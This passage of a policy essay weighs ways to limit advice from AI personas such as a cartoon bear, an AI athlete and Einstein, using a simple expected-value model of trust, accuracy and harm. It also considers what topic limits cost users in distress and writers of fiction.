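| Bar some identities | No bear, if the ban covers children's characters | No athlete, if the ban covers sports stars | No Einstein, if the ban covers the dead |

Disclosure is the easiest policy to apply and works best for the Einstein persona. A note that Einstein rejected black holes, and that later observations proved him wrong, would turn a mistake into a good lesson in the history of physics. Disclosure does much less for the woman who asks the bear about ibuprofen, since she already knows he is not real.

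If the model drops the persona, the user still gets an answer, but without the bear's voice and name. The company could instruct the model to do this, but instructions may become less effective in long conversations, as the therapist characters' warnings did. A separate program that checked each message for high-stakes questions before it reached the persona would probably be more reliable. It would send those questions to the same model without the description of the bear and show the reply under a plain label.

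Someone has to decide which questions count as high-stakes. Anthropic's list of high-risk recommendations, which includes medicine, law and personal investments, would be a good start. But a company that copied it would catch the question about ibuprofen and miss the one about tonight's game, because the list doesn't include sports betting.

Switching from the bear to the plain assistant also might not make users less likely to follow the advice, since warmth did not increase an assistant's influence in the experiment on flood barriers. The switch could still improve the answer, because irrelevant details in a persona's description sometimes make a model less accurate.

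Limiting a persona to advice in its own field would resemble the Federal Trade Commission's standard for expert endorsers. But the rule fails with the athlete, who knows a great deal about basketball but may not be able to tell whether a bookmaker's odds are generous. His connection to basketball could make his betting tips more persuasive without making them profitable. The rule is also hard to apply to fictional characters. The bear's field might be honey, and the film mentor's might be life in general, which would let him advise on almost anything.

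Limiting what a persona will advise on is more useful if fans' affection for it leads them to trust its advice on subjects it isn't known for. Otherwise, the limit mostly blocks advice they would doubt anyway.

Requiring the athlete's approval for each topic would probably stop his persona from recommending bets, at least while he plays in a league that prohibits players from betting on its games. A retired player with a betting sponsor might approve the topic. Approval therefore protects the figure's interests, which are sometimes the same as the user's. It also doesn't cover individual answers, so a company could borrow the Commission's idea of checking that an endorser still holds an opinion, and have the athlete or his staff read a sample of conversations every few months.

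Barring an identity makes most sense when people use it mainly to mislead. Anthropic, for example, prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a real political candidate, and AB 489 comes close to barring AI doctors who pass for licensed humans. Banning the cartoon bear would do less good, because a user could ask an invented bear about ibuprofen instead. Removing Einstein would deprive students of a lively physics lesson and protect them from very little.

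Dropping the persona works best in these three conversations, because it removes the bear and the athlete from the risky questions and leaves the Einstein conversation unchanged. Approval is a useful addition for personas of living people. A different set of conversations could favour a different policy, especially if many involved children, who may not understand why the bear has gone.

### When more trust helps and when it harms

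A simple model shows why the same policy can be right for one question and wrong for another. Suppose a share f of users follow a piece of advice that is right with probability q. Each person who follows it gains B if it is right and loses L if it is wrong. People who ignore it neither gain nor lose. The average result per user is:

f × (qB − (1 − q)L)

The following numbers are invented. Let the advice be right 95% of the time, with a gain of 1 when it is right and a loss of 50 when it is wrong. This might describe a question about medication, where good advice saves a user some discomfort and bad advice could put her in hospital. If 40% of users follow the advice, the result is:

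0.4 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50) = −0.62

Suppose that 60% follow it when it comes from a favourite character:

0.6 × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50) = −0.93

The advice is no worse than before, but more people act on it, so it does half as much harm again. The extra trust becomes useful once the gains outweigh the losses, which happens when q is above:

L ÷ (B + L) = 50 ÷ 51 ≈ 0.98

If the advice were right 99% of the time, the result would rise from 0.20 with the plain assistant to 0.29 with the favourite character.

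This threshold depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do. For the student's question about black holes, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold is only 0.5. Einstein's popularity would then help whenever the model was right more often than wrong.

The threshold for a bet can be worked out from real odds. American bookmakers commonly ask a customer to risk $110 to win $100 on a point-spread bet, so a tipster has to be right more than:

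110 ÷ 210 ≈ 52.4%

of the time for followers to make money. If the AI athlete picks the winning side half the time, each bet loses $5 on average. Out of 1,000 users who ask, 400 might follow a plain assistant's tip and lose about $2,000 in total. If 600 followed the athlete's tip, they would lose about $3,000.

The strongest case for topic limits follows from this arithmetic, though it is an inference that none of these regulators or companies has published. A persona can raise f without raising q. If mistakes are serious enough, an AI that is right 19 times out of 20 can do more harm than good, and making it more persuasive adds to the harm. The company usually can't tell whether a particular answer is above the threshold, because that may depend on something the user has left out, such as a second prescription. Without knowing whether extra trust will help, it has little reason to give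 the answer in a beloved character's voice.

The same arithmetic supports the strongest case against such limits. Above the threshold, a limit that reduces f from 0.6 to 0.4 loses a third of the benefit. Models have improved quickly, and they may already be above the threshold on many common health questions. Wrong answers to many of those questions are also less dangerous than wrong advice about stopping a medicine. If a mistake does 5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold falls to about 0.83. A ban on every health topic would stop the film mentor from encouraging the woman to take a daily walk, which is very likely to do her good.

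The model leaves out two things that could change these conclusions. It assumes that a persona makes people follow good and bad advice more often by the same amount. If the favourite character raised the share following good advice to 60%, but the share following bad advice stayed at 40%, the first example would give:

0.6 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 50 = −0.43

The extra trust would then reduce the harm, even though the AI is still right only 95% of the time. People might manage this if they knew enough to spot bad advice, but the woman knows little about how her tablets work.

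The model also assumes that nothing happens to people who get no advice, but they may do something worse on their own or ask a less reliable source. For someone who has already decided to stop her tablets, a good answer is therefore more helpful, and no answer more harmful, than the model implies.

### What a limit could cost

A well-liked figure may reach people who ignore doctors and health campaigns. Emily Moyer-Gusé's model of entertainment and persuasion supports this idea, as does Elmo's success in getting children to choose broccoli. A man who throws away letters from his clinic might book a blood-pressure check because an AI version of his favourite footballer suggested it.

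A company could keep much of this benefit by letting the persona give general advice that a qualified person has already checked. The footballer could recommend a blood-pressure check, explain what happens at one and help the man find a clinic. The limit would apply when the man asked which medicine to take. In terms of the model, the persona would raise f mainly where someone has reason to believe q is high. Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction by exempting general information from professional review.

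A more urgent objection is that a refusal could leave a distressed user with nobody to talk to, since someone may confide in a persona at two in the morning because no one else is available. SB 243 requires a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but a phone number may feel inadequate to a person who has just worked up the courage to say something.

Refusing to answer is one way to apply a topic limit, but it is a bad one when the user is in danger. OpenAI's idea of safe completion allows a more helpful response. If the woman asks whether she can stop her tablets, the software could explain that stopping some blood-pressure medicines suddenly is dangerous, that tiredness is a common side effect and that a doctor may be able to change the dose or the drug. It could also ask whether she has fainted or had chest pain, and tell her to get urgent help if she has.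 The software could do all this without the mentor's voice, and she would not be left to decide alone.

Limits may also burden fiction and satire. Judge Kozinski's worry about overprotection in the Vanna White case also applies to rules that protect listeners. A detective story may need a poisoner who understands poisons, and a satirist may want a fake politician who gives terrible financial advice. The European Commission recognises this problem in its labelling rules, which are lighter for creative works, and it links this lighter treatment to freedom of expression and the freedom of the arts.

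One reply is to limit only advice about the user's own life. A cartoon bear could then prescribe honey to a sick rabbit in a story, but the software would drop the persona when the user asked what to take for her own back pain. The Commission's rule for deepfakes that are both informative and creative suggests that the software could treat mixed cases as real questions. For example, a user might say that her character takes blood-pressure tablets and then ask for the exact dose that would be safe to skip.

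Software would still make mistakes in sorting stories from real questions. Suppose that 100 out of every 10,000 messages to a storytelling app are high-stakes questions about the user's own life. A program that catches 95% of them, and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, would interrupt:

95 real questions + 198 harmless messages = 293 messages

About two-thirds of the interruptions would be mistakes. These numbers are invented too, but the problem arises whenever risky messages are rare. A novelist writing a hospital drama could have her surgeon character replaced by a plain assistant every few pages. An app could reduce the damage by asking, "Is this for the story or for you?" before switching. Some users would lie, but the woman with the tablets has no particular reason to.

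Breaking character could also hurt the user, as Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius fear reminders do. A sudden change of voice might feel like rejection, particularly if the user has just admitted something painful. She might learn to avoid the subject to keep the mentor in character, and then nobody would hear about her dizzy spells.

The harm may depend on how the software switches from the persona to an assistant. An abrupt notice in legal language would probably be the worst design. Instead, the mentor could tell the user, in his usual unhurried way, that he doesn't know her prescription and that she deserves an answer from someone who does. A clearly labelled assistant could then explain the risks of stopping the medication, help her list her symptoms for the pharmacist and let her return to the mentor afterwards. This design still relies on her trust in him, but uses it to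 send her to a pharmacist who can check the answer.
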